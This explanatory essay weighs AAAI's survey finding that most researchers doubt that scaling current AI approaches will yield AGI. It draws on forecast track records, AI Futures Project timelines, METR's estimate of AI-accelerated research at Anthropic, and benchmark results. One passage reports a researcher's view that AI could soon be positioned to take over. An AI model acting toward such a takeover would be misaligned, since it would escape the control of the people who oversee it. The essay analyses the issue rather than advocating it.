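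One commenter agreed with Bouchard's general point but thought the survey was too weak to justify such confidence. Even if 76% of experts call something "unlikely", most experts might still give it a chance of 10% or more, which the commenter considered more than enough reason to prepare for AGI. This objection is about the survey itself, but most of the others come from wider debates about AGI and were not necessarily made with the survey in mind.

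### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

The commenter's claim can be checked against the published figures. Suppose the 24% who did not express doubt all gave scaling at least a 10% chance of producing AGI. Then a majority of respondents gave it at least that chance if just over a third of the doubters did too. That is quite plausible, since many people would call a 15% chance "unlikely".

A second commenter replied that the figure is consistent with such a majority but doesn't establish that one exists. A third said that people attach very different numbers to words like "unlikely". The original commenter had also assumed that respondents could answer "not sure", which would make "unlikely" a more deliberate choice. AAAI has not published the list of answer options, so nobody in the thread could check this.

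The objection is much stronger against extreme confidence that AGI is far away. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. A survey respondent might have answered "very unlikely" because she gave scaling a 5% chance of being enough. If she also thought that successful scaling had an even chance of producing AGI by then, her overall estimate would be at least 2.5%, or 25 times Bouchard's upper limit.

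However, Bouchard's main argument, which doesn't depend on the survey, is that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, that current systems learn very slowly, and that scaling won't change this. In the forum thread, Bouchard also acknowledged often shortening AAAI's result to a belief that LLMs won't scale to AGI, although the survey question was broader.

The commenters then argued about what a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify. One thought it was enough to support the movement's current spending on AI, even given the good the money could do elsewhere. Another replied that this depends on how likely such AI is in later decades and on the yearly risk of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war. Both could accept AAAI's result, because they disagree about priorities.

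### A method or a date?

Someone who expects AGI soon can also accept the 76% figure. AAAI asked whether a method would be enough, not when AGI would arrive, and companies don't have to use only one method. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. His case relied on four sources of progress: larger initial training, reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent. On the narrowest reading of "current AI approaches", only the first would count as scaling. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd found that all four were still working.

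Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of being enough. If it is enough, she thinks there is a 90% chance of AGI by 2035. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 50% chance that new ideas will produce AGI by the same year. Her overall chance of AGI by 2035 is:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58$$

She could truthfully tell AAAI that scaling is "unlikely" to yield AGI while thinking AGI by 2035 more likely than not.

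The weak point of this argument is the 50% chance that new ideas will produce AGI by 2035 if scaling isn't enough. New ideas contribute 40 of the 58 percentage points, and the researcher's doubts about scaling give her no reason to expect those ideas by 2035. The table shows how the total changes with her confidence in new ideas and in scaling. The chance of AGI by 2035 if scaling is enough stays at 90% throughout.

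| Chance that new ideas produce AGI by 2035 if scaling isn't enough | Total if scaling has a 5% chance of being enough | Total if 20% | Total if 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 58% | 70% |
| 30% | 33% | 42% | 60% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 50% |

The answer to AAAI's question makes little difference to someone who expects new ideas to come quickly. Lowering the chance that scaling is enough from 20% to 5% takes only six points off the total in the top row, but almost halves it in the bottom row. Doubts about scaling therefore justify longer timelines mainly for people who also doubt that researchers will soon find something better.

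Recent history gives some support to a fairly high estimate of the chance that researchers will find new ideas. No widely known reasoning models existed in mid-2022, but within three years discussions of AGI had to take them into account. Companies also have far more money and staff to try alternatives than AI researchers had in earlier decades.

Bouchard took the other side in the forum thread, citing the AAAI report's pages on open problems and arguing that people who haven't studied past failures to solve such problems easily think AGI is closer than it is. Bouchard added that even computer vision had advanced slowly compared with language. That is a reason to keep the number low, though past attempts failed with much less computing power.

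The two chances in the example are also connected. If scaling isn't enough, that may be because AGI is harder than the optimists thought, which should lower the chance of reaching it by other means. Investors might also lose interest, leaving less money for new ideas. A researcher should therefore base the second number on how quickly new ideas would come after scaling had fallen short, not on her general confidence in human ingenuity.

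Other surveys, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), have asked experts about dates directly. LEAP regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports an average expert estimate of 23% for a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. One reader objected that this summary misreported the answers, so the figure needs some caution. But a group of experts can mostly doubt scaling and still take such a scenario seriously.

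### Do company researchers know better?

These researchers also object that AAAI mostly asked the wrong people. Two-thirds of its respondents were academics, who usually can't examine AI companies' unreleased models or run experiments on the same scale. If those models were much better than the public ones, the academics wouldn't know.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested to Barfield that optimists are more likely to join AI companies. This could explain why company staff seem more hopeful, even if they know nothing that academics don't.

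In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 700 doubt that scaling will produce AGI and 300 do not. If 20% of the doubters and 60% of the others join companies, the companies end up with 320 researchers, of whom 44% are doubters. The universities keep 680, of whom 82% are doubters. Company and university researchers would then seem to disagree about the evidence, even though nobody had changed their mind. A survey of either group would misrepresent the field, where 70% are doubters.

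The career explanation weakens AAAI's result, but it equally weakens the claim that optimism inside companies must come from inside knowledge. Company staff also have a financial interest in AGI, particularly if they own shares. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt and an AAAI fellow, told Barfield that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought matching human intelligence would "take a long time, if ever".

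A dispute from November 2026 shows why both access and money matter. METR had just estimated in a report that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026) pointed out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

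The redactions support the complaint about academics, because they mean that important evidence about AI progress exists only inside companies. They also support the reply, because a company with much to gain decides how much of that evidence outsiders see. Neither fact shows that METR's estimate was wrong.

Giving academics the same data as researchers at AI companies would probably not settle the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, observes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

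The RAND review is more sympathetic to financial interests than Kersting is, treating investment as an informed bet by people who stand to lose money if they are wrong. But investors can bet on an AI company without betting on AGI. Bouchard told the forum that every available analyst report showed investors expecting much more ordinary products, such as better office software and customer-service chatbots. Another commenter made the same distinction without Bouchard's pessimism, saying that AI could be extremely valuable by making office workers more productive, even if it could not replace them.

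### The record of past forecasts

A better way to compare these groups is by how well they have predicted AI progress. People who expect AGI soon often argue that researchers have been too slow to recognise this progress, and are probably making the same mistake when they doubt scaling.

Much of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the October 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All the researchers had recently published at one of six leading venues, including AAAI's own conference. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science.

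Each person gave three combinations of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which produced the 50% date of 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

The exact dates are not very reliable, because they changed a great deal with the form of the question. Half the participants were given probabilities and named the years by which they expected them to be reached, which put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half were given years and estimated the probabilities, which put it 34 years away. The date for automating every occupation was 2116, nearly 70 years later than the date for automating every task. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks,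 so a gap that large is hard to justify.

The shift towards earlier dates is more believable than the dates themselves. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years. But the longer history is mixed, since researchers in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey and earlier dates for only three.

A revised forecast was also not necessarily wrong. Machines that can do every task had not arrived by 2023, so the change from 2060 to 2047 can't show which date is closer to the truth. Testing the accuracy of forecasts requires predictions about events that have since happened.

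Todd found a striking underestimate of AI progress in the next survey of the series, from December 2024, which had more than 1,000 respondents. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This underestimate is especially relevant to the AAAI survey because similar researchers answered it at about the same time, at some point between summer 2024 and March 2025.

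Todd then scored a range of forecasts against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
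| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at current rates | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
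| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb was that whatever the leaders expected within six months would happen in six to 18 months. Despite their financial interests, the leaders' forecasts were evidently more useful over this period than the superforecasters'.

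Todd had taken a side in the debate he was scoring, but he counted his own errors too. Two of his formal forecasts fell outside the ranges he had given, both because they predicted slower progress than occurred. A more serious limitation is that the largest misses were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The forecasts about the wider economy were much closer, and the one about GDP and employment was right.

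Bouchard's example of chess helps explain why this matters. In 1996, a computer that could not play chess would clearly have been far from AGI, but IBM's Deep Blue played it very well and AGI did not follow. Similarly, a model's failure at FrontierMath in 2026 would have been good evidence against imminent AGI, but success is weaker evidence for it, because a system can pass the test and still lack other abilities. The comparison is imperfect, since Deep Blue could do nothing else and the 2026 models could do a great many things.

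Researchers can also underestimate progress without being wrong about scaling. Todd said his early forecasts were too low mainly because he wasn't sure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. The first widely known reasoning model appeared that year. If new training methods caused much of the acceleration, a researcher could have correctly judged that the scaling of 2024 wasn't enough but underestimated how quickly something better would come along. In the earlier example, she would keep her 20% for scaling and raise her 50% for new ideas.

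The forecasters with the shortest timelines made errors in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In April 2025, a few weeks after the AAAI report came out, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, which described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), later checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, and raised that estimate to 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At 75%, a change that takes a year in the scenario would take 16 months. This error is much smaller than the one that the researchers surveyed in December 2024 made about open problems in mathematics.

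### Where the short-timeline forecasters stand

Even in April 2025, the scenario's authors considered 2027 only the single most likely year for AGI, and their medians were somewhat later. Someone can consistently give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and think that AGI will probably come after it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since revised its forecasts several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

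Then METR's estimate for Anthropic came out, and the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI that concern cognitive work. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

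They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff's work, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

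The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Most rely on METR's report or on information from Anthropic, so if those sources overstate how much AI is helping, several of the dates will be too early.

The last method also relies on futures that the group's own model had rated very improbable three months before. The model contains many uncertain quantities, so it produces a range of possible futures. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, and discarded the futures that didn't fit. Even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. A model that was so wrong about the present could also be wrong about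 the next step, in either direction.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could be in a position to take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also reports that many people remain sceptical.

Hardly any of this requires scaling alone to produce AGI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on AI taking over AI research, after which it could look for whatever current methods lack. A respondent who told AAAI that scaling was "very unlikely" to work could accept the whole argument. If scaled-up models invented the missing method themselves, it would be unclear whether scaling had "yielded" AGI, so she might be unsure how to answer the question again.

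Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable doing so. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he suggests that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. He also objects that faster AI research is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI might become excellent at improving AI. They doubt the next step, that it will become better than top experts at nearly everything else, because that may require data from fields where collecting it is slow.

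An automated researcher can test a new training method on a computer in hours or days, but it would still have to wait five years to learn whether a drug is safe for patients to take for that long. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. METR's report doesn't address it. Such a bottleneck could make Lifland and colleagues' date for AI that beats experts at almost everything years too early, even if their date for a superhuman AI researcher is right.

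## Has AI progress since the survey shown the respondents right or wrong?

The respondents would be proved wrong only if scaling current approaches, rather than a new method, produced AGI. AAAI set no deadline, so the question stays open until AGI arrives.

Some people in the industry think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. In November, the AI Futures Project, whose predicted dates are among the earliest, still placed AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks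 in the future.

Progress can be evidence before AGI arrives, and Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far it should move someone:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of such progress if scaling will yield AGI}}{\text{chance of such progress if it won't}}$$

The table applies the rule to three people who doubted scaling in early 2025. Each column uses a different value for the fraction on the right.

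| Chance given to scaling in early 2025 | Progress twice as likely if scaling will work | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| 15% | 26% | 41% | 59% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |

A respondent who answered "very unlikely" and meant 5% could accept strong evidence that scaling will produce AGI and still think it unlikely, while one who answered "unlikely" and meant 30% should need much less evidence to change sides. AAAI did not publish how many respondents gave each answer, so nobody can say how many of the 76% who gave one or the other should have changed their minds by now. People also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Progress in mathematics and programming is almost no evidence for anyone who thinks AI would have mastered both whether or not it was on the way to AGI.

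### Had progress levelled off?

TechSpot's claim in March 2025 that the best models' performance had plateaued was wrong.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures of AI ability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted these best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, which allows a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, indicating steady progress with no plateau.

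METR's measurements of task length suggest the same. METR times human experts on various tasks, then finds the longest tasks that AI agents complete reliably. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. At the older pace, the length slightly more than triples in a year, while doubling every three and a half months makes it almost 11 times as long.

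Scores on individual tests rose just as quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, a set of rule-finding puzzles on which o3 had matched people. In May 2025 Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored only 3% on the new test. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. Mowshowitz relayed that result from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

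ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with game-like environments that come with no instructions or goals, so the model has to work out its task by trial and error. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with 30.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software.

Todd found that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. The benchmark measures a narrower ability, solving mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. A high score does not show whether AI can answer questions that no mathematician has answered.

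The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is strong evidence that AI kept improving after 2024. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided much of the approach, so the proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together on a problem where mistakes are easy to detect.

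These results don't refute Russell's narrower claim, which concerned only scaling "in the conventional sense". Epoch AI's analysis is a poor test of whether progress in ordinary language models was slowing, because most of the curves it tried could not bend downwards. Bengio and colleagues did find in early 2026 that more computing power for initial training still helped, which counts against Russell's claim. But the latest edition of AI100, a study that experts compile every five years, also describes scaling as hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. Scaling could be hitting limits while AI improves faster than ever, if something else is causing the improvement.

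### How much of the progress came from scaling?

Epoch AI could not isolate a single cause of the acceleration. Within the same few months, developers began using more computing power for each answer, doing more reinforcement learning after initial training, and having models write out their reasoning, so a chart of scores over time can't separate the effects of these changes.

Agent software is easier to study, because a tester can change it without changing the model. It controls which tools the model can use, what text it receives and what feedback it gets on its actions. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, describes a test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software. The language model GLM-5.1 initially solved 52.5% of the tasks, and it solved 65.5% when the tools, context and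 feedback were changed but its parameters were not. A hundred tasks is a small sample, so the true gain could be several points larger or smaller.

ARC-AGI-3 gives a more dramatic example. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the testers used an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard software, the model presumably has to reconstruct some of that reasoning at each step. The adapter is a piece of engineering that lets a model use abilities it already has. It is not scaling in the ordinary sense, and not much of a new idea about intelligence. Some of the limits AI appeared to have in early 2025 may therefore have come from the software around the models.

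Larger training runs and better algorithms are harder to tell apart than they sound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a common way to combine them:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{compute multipliers}$$

A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that has the same effect as extra computing power. If a new training technique gets the same result with half the computing power, the multiplier is 2. On this account, a developer who finds such a technique makes as much progress as one who doubles the hardware, but only doubling the hardware counts as scaling.

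But the size of a multiplier can depend on scale. Suppose a technique saves nothing on a small model, half the computing on a medium one and nine-tenths on a very large one. A company that adopted the technique years ago and now builds larger models will appear to be getting better at algorithms, though it has discovered nothing new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 could have come from only two innovations whose value grows with computing power: the switch to transformers from an older kind of network, and the better balance between model size and data demonstrated with Chinchilla. The evidence relies on extrapolation and doesn't cover reasoning models, but it does show that progress credited to new algorithms rather than scaling can depend on both.

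### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about AI progress in 2026 comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

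The measure behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's figures:

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
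| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Unreleased models matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

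METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided its models for free. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. This finding about the cause is the most useful one for the AAAI question.

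Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that this implies methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Effective compute is the product of training compute and compute multipliers, so their growth rates add up. If each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. If the total has doubled to four while training compute still contributes one, the multipliers must now contribute three. Methods would then be improving three times as fast as before, the top of Cotra's range.

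If METR's estimate is right and training compute kept growing at its old rate, the share of growth that came from scaling in the narrow sense of adding training compute fell from half before the acceleration to a quarter after it. Even if training compute had supplied all of the earlier growth, it would now supply only half. On these assumptions, most, or at least half, of Anthropic's progress in the year to October 2026 came from better methods.

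Computing power could still deserve much of the credit for those methods. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and someone with a hundred ideas and no computers will learn very little. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the two inputs combine like this:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

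Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. If it raises labour and research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, though this depends on how much computing power Anthropic added, which it has not published.

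None of these calculations lists scaling as a separate item. Computing power for experiments means more hardware, as scaling does, but the company uses it to find new methods rather than to enlarge a model. A respondent who told AAAI that bigger models would not be enough to produce AGI was not predicting anything about bigger research budgets.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that AI progress has come largely from companies buying more chips, and that continuing to do so after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Companies can't keep this up indefinitely, so progress should slow if AGI has not arrived by then. A respondent who expected scaling to become unaffordable before it produced AGI could still be right, despite what happened in 2026.

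### What the progress means under each reading

How well the 76% has held up depends on what "current AI approaches" meant to the people who answered.

| Reading | Effect of the progress on the respondents' doubts |
|---|---|
| Larger LLMs alone | Little; the acceleration came with reasoning models |
| LLMs with reinforcement learning and inference-time scaling | Weakens them considerably |
| Deep learning in general | Weakens them at least as much |
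| All existing AI methods | Weakens them most |

If scaling is read most narrowly, as increasing size alone, the doubters have a reasonable case. Developers stopped relying on size alone, and the fastest gains came when they added other methods. This suggests that developers, who had the most to gain from plain scaling, found something they preferred. It doesn't prove that size alone would have failed, since nobody has spent the same money on initial training alone to find out.

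On the second reading, progress since the survey counts much more heavily against the 76%. Reasoning models existed before the survey closed, and developers since then seem largely to have applied the same method with more computing power. Someone who thought in early 2025 that this method would soon stop producing gains should have been surprised by the results on ARC-AGI-2 and astonished by those on the Riemann hypothesis. However, companies keep their training methods secret, and the faster improvement in methods that Cotra inferred may include ideas that nobody had in early 2025. If so, "current approaches" would not cover all of the systems of 2026, and their results would count less against the 76%.

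The broadest reading includes symbolic AI, and both sides of the old argument over it can cite the mathematics as evidence. Rossi had recommended that a language model propose an answer and that a symbolic component check its logic. In the mathematics, a neural network wrote the 17 million lines, and Lean, a symbolic system, checked them. Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI can fairly call this their design. Their opponents can reply that the rules stayed outside the model, in a tool that already existed, and that the language model was what improved between 2025 and 2026. Either way, the combination uses methods that were available when AAAI asked its question.

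### The gaps that remain

This progress would matter less if AI still lacked something that more progress of the same kind can't supply. Reliability may be one such thing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to show whether a model that solves one also solves the others.

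The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Part of the drop is to be expected, because a model that makes random mistakes 3% of the time will give four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. The drop therefore mostly reflects how small error rates add up, rather than a hidden weakness, and this matters a great deal for a system that has to carry out a long chain of steps.

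The team also picked the exam's starting questions to expose failures. It kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if such a failure would seem absurd. The scores are a fair guide to which models depend more on luck, but not to how often AI fails at ordinary tasks.

The models' errors are more informative. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped far less with these than with text and symbols. In March 2025, Narayanan doubted that more time on each answer would be a "silver bullet". That looks right for images, because a model that misreads an image can keep reasoning from the same mistake.

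Two other tests found similar weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. Errors in perception caused 53% of them, wrong inferences about things not directly visible caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused only 5%. The models also tended to fail in the same way. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions, three times each, and on 16% of the questions every model failed all three times. The 16% figure predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested.

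Abstract reasoning accounted for only a small share of the errors, which is some evidence against critics who expected logic to be the obstacle, including the many respondents who favoured symbolic techniques. The evidence is not conclusive, because a test built from pictures will naturally produce more errors of perception than of logic. Together with the results in mathematics, though, it suggests that reasoning did not remain the weakest point for long.

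Models have also scored higher than people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgements about space and movement, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about how objects relate to one another, such as which is closer, while people answered 87.2% correctly. On questions that involved a threshold, such as whether something counts as near, the model scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. The models had no components designed specifically for three-dimensional space, and the researchers could not tell whether scale, data or something else explained the results.

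A deeper gap may lie between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks without them, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They run open-ended evaluations that give agents long, messy projects. In one, frontier agents wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the evaluation with better models.

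This can be consistent with METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those while barely improving on others. An assistant could also speed up a laboratory by writing code and monitoring experiments while people decide which questions are worth asking, yet still produce a bad paper when left alone.

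The mathematics and programming results fit the same pattern. Epoch AI cautioned that the three measures on which it found acceleration were concentrated in those two fields, where answers are easy to check. The remaining disagreement about scaling seems most likely to be decided by whether skill at such tasks carries over to tasks whose answers are hard to check. If it does, the respondents will probably prove wrong on all but the narrowest reading. If it doesn't, AI could still fall short of AGI even after solving every problem with a checkable answer.

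Better tests may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to *METR Time Horizons*, at least one of three things must be true: models can reach the top of today's benchmarks without being AGI, the recent pace is temporary, or AGI will come in the late 2020s. For the 76% of respondents who thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI to be right, at least one of the first two must be true.

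### What the panel and AAAI have said since

The panel's later statements give little sign of whether its members have changed their minds. The discussion of AGI between Hoos, Horvitz and Russell went online in December 2025, but it was probably several months old by then. UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced an AAAI webinar on the same subject, with the same speakers and moderator, for 16 June 2025. If the video is a recording of that webinar, it was made three months after the report and before nearly all the results described here. AIhub's page for the video names the speakers but doesn't summarise their views.

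More discussions followed in 2026. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) presents one on perception and reality between Brooks, Dietterich, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, and Marcus, who was not on the original panel. A third, on reasoning, included Hoos and covered why AI models shouldn't imitate human reasoning (AIhub, 2026). The fifth, in June, was about AI agents. The published descriptions list subjects and speakers but don't mention a new verdict on scaling.

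Bengio, who contributed to the AGI chapter, joined a Davos discussion about ways to develop AI beyond traditional scaling. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* reports that the participants agreed on many of current systems' limitations. But the organisers chose the theme, so the agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

AAAI does not appear to have asked its community the scaling question again. Underline's *The Future of AI Research*, the page for the webinar series based on the report, cites only the original 475 respondents. Comparing a new survey with the first would be complicated because "current AI approaches" would now mean those of late 2026. If the share of doubters fell, researchers might have gained confidence in the methods of 2025, or they might have better methods in mind. AAAI could separate these explanations by asking about each set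 of methods by name.
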